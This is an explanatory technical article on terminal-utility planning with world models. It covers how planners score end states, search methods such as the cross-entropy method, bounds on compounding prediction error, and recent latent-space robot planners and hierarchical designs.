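# Terminal-utility planning in AI systems: how it works and how reliable it is

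## What a terminal-utility planner is

A terminal-utility planner is a component of an AI system that ranks plans by the state of the world each would end in. It predicts the end state for each candidate plan, scores it, and selects the plan with the highest average score. Events along the way affect the choice only through their effect on the end state. Chess programs and industrial controllers have used closely related procedures for decades. Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 has been on real and simulated robots that plan with neural networks trained on video.

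### The rule

The *state*, written $s_t$, describes the world at step $t$, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the position and speed of every joint in a robot arm. An *action* $a_t$ is something the system can do at that step. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Programmers can write one by hand, as they do with the rules of chess, or train one on recorded experience. People also use the term in other ways, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. For planning, it is enough to define a world model as a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ over next states.

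A *plan* is a sequence of actions $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$, and its length $H$ is the *planning horizon*. To work out where a plan leads, the planner feeds the current state and the first action into the world model, feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and carries on for $H$ steps. This chain of predictions is a *rollout*. The *utility* $U(s_H)$ is a number for the last state alone, high for good outcomes. The planner picks

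$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(s_H) \mid s_0, a\,\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is a probability-weighted average, the sum of each possible end state's utility times its probability. Engineers often reverse the sign of the utility, call the result a terminal cost, and minimise it, which leads to the same choice.

### One decision by hand

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel across a yard to an office. The planner *proposes* three candidate plans: take the ramp, which is short but wet; go round by the corridor, whose far door is sometimes locked; or wait for the lift, which is unreliable. It *rolls out* each plan in the world model, which gives two possible end states per plan. It then *scores* each end state, giving 100 for a parcel delivered on time, 80 for one delivered late, 30 for one undelivered but intact, and 0 for a broken one.

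| Plan | One possible end state | The other | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | on time: 0.7 × 100 | broken: 0.3 × 0 | 70 |
| Corridor | late: 0.9 × 80 | undelivered: 0.1 × 30 | 75 |
| Lift | late: 0.6 × 80 | undelivered: 0.4 × 30 | 60 |

The planner *selects* the corridor. A planner that considered only the likeliest end state of each plan would have taken the ramp, since 100 beats 80. The margin is also thin: had the world model put the ramp's chance of success at 0.76 instead of 0.70, the ramp would have won by 76 to 75. (Lateness counts here only because the state includes the time of day. Leave the clock out of the state and no utility function can penalise a late delivery.)

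Now the robot *executes* the plan. It could drive the whole route without reconsidering, but most systems carry out only the first part and then check again. Suppose the robot reaches a corner and its camera shows that the far door is shut. The planner *replans* from this new starting state. Continuing down the corridor would now certainly leave the parcel undelivered, which is worth 30. Going back to the ramp gives a late delivery with probability 0.7, worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the robot turns round. Control engineers call this pattern model predictive control. They also call it receding-horizon control, because the horizon moves forward with every new plan.

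Replanning lets the robot react to what it finds, but the planner's scores don't account for that ability. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Two ten-step routes lead to a goal, each through a door, and one of the doors is locked at random. A wrong guess adds eight steps, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and the detour to it adds two steps, so checking first takes 12. But a planner that scores fixed sequences of actions skips the switch. No fixed sequence can depend on what the switch will show, so the planner scores the detour as two wasted steps.

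### Utility at the end, rewards on the way

A good deal of the planning literature maximises something other than $\mathbb{E}[U(s_H)]$, and the formulas look similar enough to cause confusion. Many planners add up a reward at every step:

$$J_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking an action in a state (a running cost is the same thing with the sign reversed), and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Others add an estimate of everything that will follow after the horizon, a *terminal value function* $V$:

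$$J_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^H V(s_H)\right]$$

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) give both formulas in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* and point out that $J_{\text{run}}$ is $J_{\text{value}}$ with $V$ set to zero everywhere. The pure end-state objective is also a special case of $J_{\text{value}}$, in which every running reward is zero and $\gamma^H V$ equals $U$.

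Terminal utilities and terminal value functions look the same in the algebra but mean different things. A terminal utility rates the end state for its own sake, as with checkmate in chess. A terminal value function forecasts what will follow the end state, so it can be right or wrong. Being a queen ahead on move twenty, for example, is valuable because of the moves still to come. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains that if the terminal cost equals the true optimal cost of everything beyond the horizon, a plan of any length, even a single step, gives the same decision as planning forever, provided no constraints apply past the horizon. This doesn't hold for a true terminal utility, because changing the step $H$ at which the state is rated changes the problem itself, so the best decision can change too.

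Any terminal utility can take the form of a sum of running rewards. Set $\gamma = 1$, pay nothing at steps $0$ to $H-2$, and at the last step pay

$$r(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(s_H) \mid s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}\right]$$

The expected value of this average is $\mathbb{E}[U(s_H)]$, so each plan's score is unchanged. The only requirement is that the reward can depend on the step number, since otherwise the planner cannot identify the last step. Alternatively, the reward at each step can be the change in utility, $U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is $U(s_H) - U(s_0)$. All plans start from the same $s_0$, so their ranking is unchanged.

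Expressing a running cost as a terminal utility is harder. If two routes end in the same state but one uses 5 units of energy and the other uses 40, a running cost on energy distinguishes them, but a function of the end state can do so only if the state description includes the energy used so far.

### How planners search

With three candidates a planner can score them all. A robot arm whose every action consists of seven numbers has infinitely many plans, and the planner has to search. Most of the learned-model planners described below use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which needs nothing from the world model except rollouts:

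1. Start with a bell curve over action sequences, usually with mean 0 and variance 1 for every number in the plan.
2. Draw a batch of sequences from it at random.
3. Roll each one out and compute the cost of its end state.
4. Keep the cheapest few, called the elites.
5. Move the bell curve so that its mean and spread match those of the elites, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, output the mean.

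In a toy example, the plan is a single number, how hard to push, and the best push is 2. The first batch is −0.9, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.4. Keeping the best two gives a mean of 1.0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.4. The next batch, drawn around 1.0, is 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7, and its best two give a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.2. The mean is moving toward 2, but the spread is halving, so with batches this small the search may stop short of 2. Real planners draw hundreds of samples to make that less likely. Even so, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) states that CEM has no guarantee of finding the best plan and gets harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

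In the version that *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes, and in several others, the final plan output in step 6 is an average of the elites. The planner may never have rolled out this average. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs into it.

The way a planner draws its samples also affects how well it works. A variant called iCEM draws sequences in which neighbouring actions resemble each other, so the candidates move smoothly. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), this change alone raised the number of tasks solved from 62 to 71 out of 96 with one world model and from 68 to 78 with another. The first gain is statistically borderline (p = 0.049), and the evidence for the second is stronger.

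Because a neural world model is differentiable, *gradient search* can compute how a small change in each action would change the end-state cost. The planner adjusts all the actions slightly to lower that cost, then repeats. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), this worked much worse than CEM. Its success rate was 22% against CEM's 80% at steering a ball through a maze, and 28% against 86% on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. More elaborate gradient methods do better, and the one in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) roughly matched CEM over short horizons and beat it over long ones.

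*Tree search* suits problems with a limited set of actions, such as board games. The planner considers each possible action from the current state, then each action from the resulting states, scores the states at the ends of the branches, and passes the scores back towards the root. At an opponent's move, it passes back the score that is worst for the planner.

### From chess programs to learned models

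In computing, the idea has its longest record in tree search. In 1948 Alan Turing and David Champernowne designed a chess program, too complex for the computers of the day, that worked through possible moves and replies, gave each resulting position a point value, and chose the move that led to the best one. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played chess without bishops on a 6×6 board. It looked four half-moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and took about 20 minutes per move. These scores were really terminal value functions, since extra material is useful only for what it lets a player do later.

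Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, has a purer example from the same year. Lev Pontryagin and his students in the Soviet Union formulated their maximum principle, a set of conditions that the best possible control must satisfy, and first applied it to maximising the final speed of a rocket. By the late 1970s process engineers were publishing on model predictive control for industrial plants, which plans over a limited horizon and constantly replans. Later designs often add a terminal cost to account for what happens after the horizon.

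Dimitri Bertsekas argues in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that these lines of work have a common structure. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks many moves ahead and then evaluates the position with a neural network, much as a predictive controller looks some steps ahead and then applies a terminal cost. Both optimise over a limited number of steps, approximate the value of what comes after, and repeat the process as they move forward.

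AlphaZero used the rules of the game as its world model. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned its own world model. MuZero turns an observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning, and searches by predicting how it would change. It remained superhuman at the board games and set a new best result on 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

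### Planning towards a goal image

The form that researchers have studied most in 2025 and 2026 also predicts in a learned space, but drops the reward. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. An *encoder* network turns the current camera image into a *latent state* $z_0$ and the goal picture into another, $z_g$. A *predictor* network rolls a plan forward from $z_0$ to a predicted end state $\hat z_H$, and the terminal cost is the distance between the two:

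$$C(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

A new task then needs only a new picture, with no reward function or retraining. However, the method depends entirely on latent distance being a sensible measure of success, and that distance can be misleading.

DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Zhou and colleagues trained only the predictor, on recorded trajectories, to minimise the squared error in predicting the next latent state. Executing one CEM plan from start to finish solved 80% of maze tasks, and replanning along the way raised that to 98%. Replanning also raised the success rate from 74% to 96% on a task of getting through a door in a wall, but only from 86% to 90% on Push-T.

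Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC applies this method to physical robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The training objective includes a two-step rollout, in which the predictor runs on its own output, because errors grow over a rollout. The planner measures distance as the sum of absolute differences rather than squared differences. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

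LeWorldModel is much smaller and learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. A known risk of this approach is that the encoder can map every image to the same latent state, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution.

| | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel |
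| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | frozen image model | frozen video model | learned with the predictor |
| Numbers in a latent state | 75,264 | 360,448 | 192 |
| Predictor parameters | about 19 million | about 300 million | about 10 million |
| CEM samples × rounds | 100 × 10 (timing test) | 800 × 10 | 300 × 10, or × 30 on Push-T |
| Time per plan | 53 seconds | 16 seconds | under 1 second |
| Executed before replanning | first few actions | first action | the whole plan |

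The times come from different hardware and settings. In their own comparison, Maes and colleagues found LeWorldModel up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Speed matters because each decision can require thousands of predictions. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner looks five predictions ahead and makes up to 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions per decision. Assran and colleagues tried the same approach with Cosmos, a video-generation model, and needed four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples.

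Planning horizons are short. Each of LeWorldModel's five predictions covers five environment steps, so a plan covers 25. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study built on a reproduction of the system, describes two published test settings. One puts the goal 25 recorded frames ahead and allows 50 steps, and the other puts it 100 frames ahead and allows 150. In the harder setting, a single plan will usually stop well short of the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC's reported manipulation runs had a horizon of one action, which moves the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. For pick-and-place, people supplied intermediate pictures (object grasped, object near its destination), and the planner pursued each for a fixed number of steps. In these cases, latent distance serves as a terminal value function. It has to indicate how promising a half-finished state is, which is harder than recognising a finished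 one.

This basic design was still in use in the autumn of 2026. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) keeps the squared latent distance, CEM and replanning, and changes only how the model learns. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a second network, trained on recorded trajectories, that proposes whole plans aimed at the goal. The frozen world model rolls out these plans, and the robot executes the one with the lowest cost before planning again. In its simplest mode, this method is the same loop the parcel robot uses, with more candidate plans.

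One thing has gone missing between the rule at the start and these systems, namely the expectation. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel each predict a single end state per plan. When chance plays no part, that is harmless. When it does, a predictor trained on squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes, and the planner scores that average instead of averaging the scores. For a squared distance the gap has an exact size:

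$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_H - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[z_H] - z_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(z_H)$$

where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the total variance of the end state. Put the goal at 0 on a line. A plan that ends at −2 or +2 with equal probability has an average end state of 0 and gets a perfect score, though its true expected cost is 4. A plan that always ends at 1 has a cost of 1, and loses.

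Chowdhury and colleagues use a frozen lake to illustrate the danger of planning with one averaged future. The direct path takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through the ice and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50, so the expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps. A detour takes 20 steps. A planner that predicts a single future somewhere between crossing and falling chooses the ice anyway. Their remedy does not retrain LeWorldModel. It samples eight futures for each plan and averages their estimated times to reach the goal. Combined with plans that branch on what the agent observes, this method had the highest average success rate of the planners they compared on nine tasks with random and irreversible outcomes.

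## How prediction errors build up along a plan

A rollout feeds each prediction into the next, so an error at the first step carries through to the end state that the planner scores, and it may shrink or grow along the way. Some short algebra shows which to expect, and the answer differs between a model whose probabilities are slightly wrong and one whose predicted states are slightly off.

### Slightly wrong probabilities

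The usual measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones is the *total variation distance*. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes, it is their largest disagreement about the probability of any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_A \lvert p(A) - q(A)\rvert = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert p(x) - q(x)\rvert$$

If the parcel robot's model gives the wet ramp a 0.70 chance of success and the true chance is 0.76, the distance is 0.06.

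Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Now run the world and the model side by side, from the same state and with the same plan, and pair up their random outcomes so that they agree as often as possible. Two runs that have agreed so far then separate at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After $H$ steps, the probability that they have separated is at most

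$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon$$

so the predicted distribution over end states is within $H\varepsilon$ of the true one. With a utility between 0 and 1, the expected utility can be off by no more than the same amount. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 50$ that is 0.5, half of the whole scale. (The tighter expression on the left gives 0.395.)

A planner that adds up rewards has a different bound. Let each of $H$ rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward at step $t$ depends on a state whose distribution is off by at most $t\varepsilon$, so the error in the total is at most

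$$\varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}$$

This is one form of the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. With the same numbers, it gives 12.25 out of a possible 50.

The error of 12.25 in the summed reward is 24.5% of that sum's range, while the error of 0.5 in the end-state utility is 50% of its range. The sum has the smaller relative error because it includes many early rewards that the model predicts almost perfectly. An end-state utility depends only on the last state, where the error is largest. The average error along the plan is about half the final error, so over long horizons the end-state score's error is roughly twice as large relative to its range.

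These are worst cases, but examples that come close are easy to construct. Suppose a robot crosses a pond on 50 slabs of ice, each of which breaks with probability 0.01, and its model assumes that ice never breaks. If reaching the far side is worth 1, the model predicts 1 and the true value is $0.99^{50} = 0.605$, a shortfall of about 40%. If the robot instead earns 1 for each step that it begins on solid ice, the model predicts 50 and the true value is 39.5, a shortfall of only 21%. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that gets each step of a 50-step task right with probability 0.99. Many real errors do less harm, because they cancel out or concern things that don't affect the utility.

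When a planner chooses between plans, the error can enter twice, because the planner may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. Its regret can then reach $2H\varepsilon$ for an end-state utility and $\varepsilon H(H-1)$ for a sum of rewards. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, prove a limit of the second form for an algorithm that plans with an approximate model while it acts in the real environment. They measure $\varepsilon$ as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their constant is looser. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 50$, the end-state limit $2H\varepsilon$ equals 1, which doesn't rule out the planner picking the worst plan. The tighter version still allows a regret of 0.79.

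### Slightly wrong positions

Most of the robot planners in the previous section predict a single next state, so the distance between the predicted and true states is a more informative measure of their error than total variation. The total variation distance is 1 whenever the two states differ, so it is the same whether the model puts a cup one millimetre from where it ends up or in another room.

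Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the model, and suppose the model's one-step error is at most $\delta$. Let $L$ be the system's *stretch factor* (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant): two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later, if the same action is taken in both. Write $e_t$ for the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_t$ and the true state $s_t$. Then

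$$e_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t) - f(\hat s_t, a_t)\rVert}_{\text{new error, at most } \delta} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t)\rVert}_{\text{old error, stretched, at most } L e_t}$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$. The error is then at most $\delta$ after one step, $\delta + L\delta$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

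When $L = 1$, the sum is $H\delta$. The table uses $\delta = 0.01$, except in the last column, where the model is ten times as accurate.

| Stretch factor | Largest error after 50 steps | Steps before the error can reach 0.5 | The same with $\delta = 0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 19 | 42 |

The system's stability matters as much as the model's accuracy, and over long horizons it matters more. A tenfold improvement in the model allows rollouts ten times as long at $L = 1$, but only slightly more than twice as long at $L = 1.1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives essentially the same growth law and warns that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics are contractive, meaning they shrink differences.

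In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables, and varied the eigenvalue that sets how fast disturbances die out or grow. In clearly stable systems, the prediction error rose briefly and then levelled off. As the eigenvalue approached 1, predictions rapidly got worse, and beyond 1 the error grew too fast to compute or plot. They also varied the noise, the amount of data and the type of model, and concluded that the system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error.

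However, a stable system shrinks the effects of early actions as well as early errors, so the first part of a long plan may hardly affect the end state.

If utility changes gradually with position, by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then a position error of $e_H$ puts the score off by at most $K e_H$. This condition can fail when a cup is near the edge of a table, because a centimetre can be the difference between full utility and none.

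### Inputs unlike the training data

The derivation above assumes that the model's one-step error is at most $\delta$ at the *predicted* state $\hat s_t$, but developers usually measure that error on real states. After a few steps of a rollout, the model's input is its own earlier prediction, which may look like nothing in the training data. *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch as a separate problem from the propagation of earlier errors. For example, an image model might predict a cup half sunk into the table. No recording contains such a scene, so training has done little to determine what the model predicts next.

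A small change to the algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose the one-step error is $\delta$ on the real trajectory and rises by $c$ for every unit of distance away from it. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le (L + c)\,e_t + \delta$$

so unfamiliar inputs have the same effect as extra stretch. In a system with $L = 1$, a value of $c = 0.1$ raises the possible error after 50 steps from 0.5 to 11.6. A test of one-step accuracy on held-out recordings would not detect the problem, because $\delta$ is the same in both cases.

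The argument about probabilities does not have this weakness. While the two paired runs agree, the model is in a state that the real world has also reached. Once they separate, the bound counts the run as a complete loss, so the model's predictions from impossible states do not affect the bound. This is an advantage only if the model's total variation error is small.

### The comparison with model-free learning

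Reinforcement learning also has *model-free* methods, which learn from experience how good each action is without predicting the states that follow. Model-based methods have a reputation for suffering much more from compounding errors. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replies that theory does not support this. In the discounted version of the simulation lemma, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon, so $\gamma = 0.98$ corresponds to about 50 steps. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most

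$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \times (\text{average one-step error})$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and the one-step error is the sum of absolute differences in probability. As a share of $V_{\max}$, the error grows in proportion to the horizon, and almost all methods that learn from single transitions do at least as badly, with or without a model. When it comes to choosing actions, popular model-free methods often have bounds that grow with the *square* of the horizon, while the model-based bound stays linear.

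Some results on Push-T, the block-pushing task, are in line with this. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares the DINO-WM planner with three methods that learn a policy and never roll out predictions. As the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps away, the planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17%. The best of the three policies also did worse on distant goals, falling from 55% to 20%.

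Jiang's argument implies that feeding predictions back into a model is not, in principle, a worse way to use data. But it does not show that the errors are small, and it doesn't cover most of the models that robot planners use. The lemma requires the model's predicted probabilities to be close to the true ones, while these networks output a single state and train on its distance from the true state. Jiang suggests that this is why the method looks worse in practice than in theory, and cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which models of raw pixels readily generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

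Training on distance is still justified if the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. With an end-state utility, this smoothness depends on the stretch factor $L$. The value of a state at step $t$ is the utility of the state where the rest of the plan ends, and a small displacement at step $t$ can grow by a factor of $L^{H-t}$ by then. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives $K\delta(L^H-1)/(L-1)$ again. The justification is therefore strongest for stable systems, where compounding errors were already the least concern. Jiang also concentrates on evaluating a fixed policy, which leaves out the effect of a search that favours plans whose utility the model overestimates.

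Replanning limits how much error builds up, because each new observation resets the accumulated error to zero. But the planner still chooses its next action using a score from the end of a full rollout. Predicting fewer steps also reduces the error, but it leaves out later outcomes. Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the error while still accounting for those outcomes.

### Training on longer predictions

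The smallest change to limit compounding error is to keep the one-step model but train it on rollouts, penalising the error at several steps instead of one, as V-JEPA 2-AC does with its two-step training term. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) went further in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, using a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly outputs the result, so it never receives its own prediction as input. In their tests, it led to better action choices than a one-step model.

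Whether either change helps depends on what the model can observe. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches for stable linear systems. If the model observes the full state and there is plenty of data, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest error, followed by a one-step model trained on rollouts and then direct multi-step prediction. The direct predictor has far more parameters to estimate from the same data, and its targets include the noise from all the intermediate steps.

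If the model's input includes only part of the state, the direct predictor is instead more accurate than the one-step model. A single camera frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, so a one-step model given only the current frame has to use a typical speed, and a rollout repeats that error at every step. The direct predictor avoids this repetition because it fits each future step separately. More data doesn't close the gap, because the one-step model's input still lacks the speed. The theory and experiments of Somalwar and colleagues indicate that these trade-offs also apply to control. Pixel-based planners are probably closer to this partial-state case unless they take in several frames, although their dynamics are not linear.

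Better prediction does not always lead to better control. Benechehab and colleagues trained one-step models to minimize a weighted sum of their prediction errors up to 2, 3, 4 or 10 steps ahead, using eight datasets from three simulated systems. When the observations were noisy, 50-step predictions became clearly more accurate on most of the datasets. They then used some of these models to control a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. Without noise, training on 2 or 4 steps gave marginally better results than ordinary training, but training on 10 steps did not, even though it produced more accurate predictions. With 1% noise, no version helped. This is only one control task, and the researchers offer several possible explanations, including a mismatch between the training objective and what control needs. A planner needs the model to rank plans correctly, and an improvement that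 shifts all the predicted end states by the same amount may leave the ranking unchanged.

Training on rollouts can even favour the wrong model when the environment is random. Jiang proves this for the kind of training that MuZero uses, which compares predicted rewards with real ones over several steps. In his example, a coin flip leads to room A or room C. Going left in A or right in C gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. A correct model draws a room at random, and half the time that room doesn't match the real one, so its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model, in which the agent always reaches a room B where both directions give 1/2, has an error of only 1/4, so training favours it. But an agent that chooses its direction based on the room it is in can get 1 every time, and the false model predicts only 1/2 for that strategy.

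### Predicting every step at once

A model can also avoid feeding its predictions back into itself by predicting all the future states together. In *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for ten model steps at a time, each covering five simulator steps on Push-T. The network builds an internal representation of each future step from the current context and the actions up to that step. Information then passes only from earlier steps' representations to later ones, before the network turns each representation into a predicted state.

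In an ordinary rollout, a small disturbance to one predicted state affects every later prediction, and the sensitivities multiply. This is the same $L^H$ effect, except that $L$ now measures how much the model, rather than the world, stretches small differences. In the parallel design, disturbing one output doesn't change the others in the same span. Errors can still spread through the internal representations, and predicting beyond one span requires feeding outputs back into the model. The team also trains the network on its own earlier predictions to prepare it for this feedback.

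All the models in the comparison used LeWorldModel's frozen encoder, so their errors are in the same units. The success rates come from CEM plans of 50 actions, which the simulator executed without replanning.

| Task | Error, step by step | Error, in parallel | Success, step by step | Success, in parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube (moving a block) | 0.046 | 0.027 | 28.7% | 39.3% |
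| Push-T | 0.185 | 0.095 | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.271 | 0.116 | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 0.027 | 0.001 | 64.3% | 96.7% |

The errors are averages over the first 15 predictions. Parallel prediction reduced the error on every task, and planning became 3.3 times faster on average. The gains in success are much less even. On Push-T the error fell by about half, but success rose by 1.7 points, which is well within chance for 300 runs. Something other than prediction must account for most of the failures there, much as the score did in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. Another parallel model in the same comparison, Fast-LeWM, had a lower error than the step-by-step model on Two-Room and yet succeeded less often, 44.3% against 49.7%. (It used a different scoring rule, so the comparison isn't clean.)

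The parallel approach also worked with a different encoder. When Feng and colleagues applied it to DINO-WM on Push-T, prediction error fell by 19% over 5 steps and by 36% over 20 steps. A larger reduction over more steps is expected if feedback caused the extra error.

### Fewer, longer steps

*Hierarchical planning* reduces the number of predictions by making each one cover more time. A high-level model predicts in long time steps towards the goal. The first state it predicts becomes a *subgoal*, and a low-level planner looks for the detailed actions that reach it. After the system carries out some of those actions, both levels replan.

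*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes a system called HWM, in which the high-level and low-level models use the same latent states. Another network condenses a stretch of detailed actions into a short list of numbers, called a *macro-action*, and the high-level planner searches over macro-actions. The researchers compared the two models' predictions up to 2 seconds ahead on robot recordings that neither model had seen. The low-level model needed up to 16 steps to make these predictions, while the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds.

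The stretch formula helps explain this crossover. At $L = 1$, the errors from sixteen small steps can add up to $16\delta$, so a single jump can have many times the error of one small step and still be more accurate than the sixteen steps combined. Over a short distance, few errors add up, so the finer model is more accurate.

| Task | Single-level planner | HWM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real robot arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
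| Real robot arm: pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

Better prediction doesn't account for all of these gains. The robot-arm tasks fail for a different reason, because the gripper has to move away from the goal picture before it can match it, and a planner that scores a nearby end state by its distance from the goal won't select that move. V-JEPA 2-AC's earlier pick-and-place successes relied on intermediate pictures that people supplied. Without them it failed every time, and HWM's subgoals largely make up for their absence. In the mazes, the size of the search also matters. A version that kept the long jumps but searched over the full lists of detailed actions instead of macro-actions succeeded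 on 37% of the longest routes.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space as well as its own time scale. Higher levels tend to drop details that change too fast to predict over a long time step. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the upper levels keep the robot's position but lose the pose of its legs. The success rate in AntMaze rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four.

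In the same paper, the team tested longer steps and a better measure of distance separately. Each helped somewhat, but together they helped much more. When the only change to single-level planning was to measure the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space, the success rate was between 22% and 31%, depending on the model. When the team kept the long jumps but used the same latent space at every level, as HWM does, three levels achieved a little over half of H-JEPA's 73%.

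On Push-T, two levels matched or beat the single-level planner at every computing budget, but three performed poorly even at the largest. Zhang and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. Higher levels take longer steps and so need longer training clips, but each clip has to fit inside one episode, and Push-T's episodes are short. As a result, a three-level model trains on only 58% of the transitions that the single-level model does, and a four-level model on 14%. Push-T also lacks a clear separation between fast and slow movements, so the upper levels had little detail to discard, and H-JEPA did no better there than HWM. On real-robot video, the team has compared H-JEPA's plans with expert recordings but has not yet run them on a robot.

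### Where the subgoals come from

A hierarchy can also make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an HWM-style upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel, and success on Push-T with goals 50 steps away fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. The lower level reached 73.3% when the researchers gave it real future states from the recordings as subgoals, so the problem was the macro-actions that the high-level search selected. These led to a predicted final state very close to the goal, but the intermediate state, which the lower level has to reach, was a poor target.

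Restricting the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data raised success to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the planner also fixed its list of subgoals at the start instead of revising them. With goals 75 steps away, success was lower with a fixed list (22.0%) than with regular revision (32.7%), though both did better than the original planner (18.0%). A fixed list preserves a good sequence of subgoals but also the errors of a long high-level rollout.

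*GEMS* (Zhao, Payani and Ding, 2026) replaces the high-level search with a trained network that proposes the state the system should be in 15 steps from now. If a stored state from the training recordings is close enough to the proposal, the planner aims for the stored state instead. In a task that involves picking up a cube, 15.5% of the proposals showed the cube already in the air when it should still have been on the table. Substituting stored states reduced this to 3.2%.

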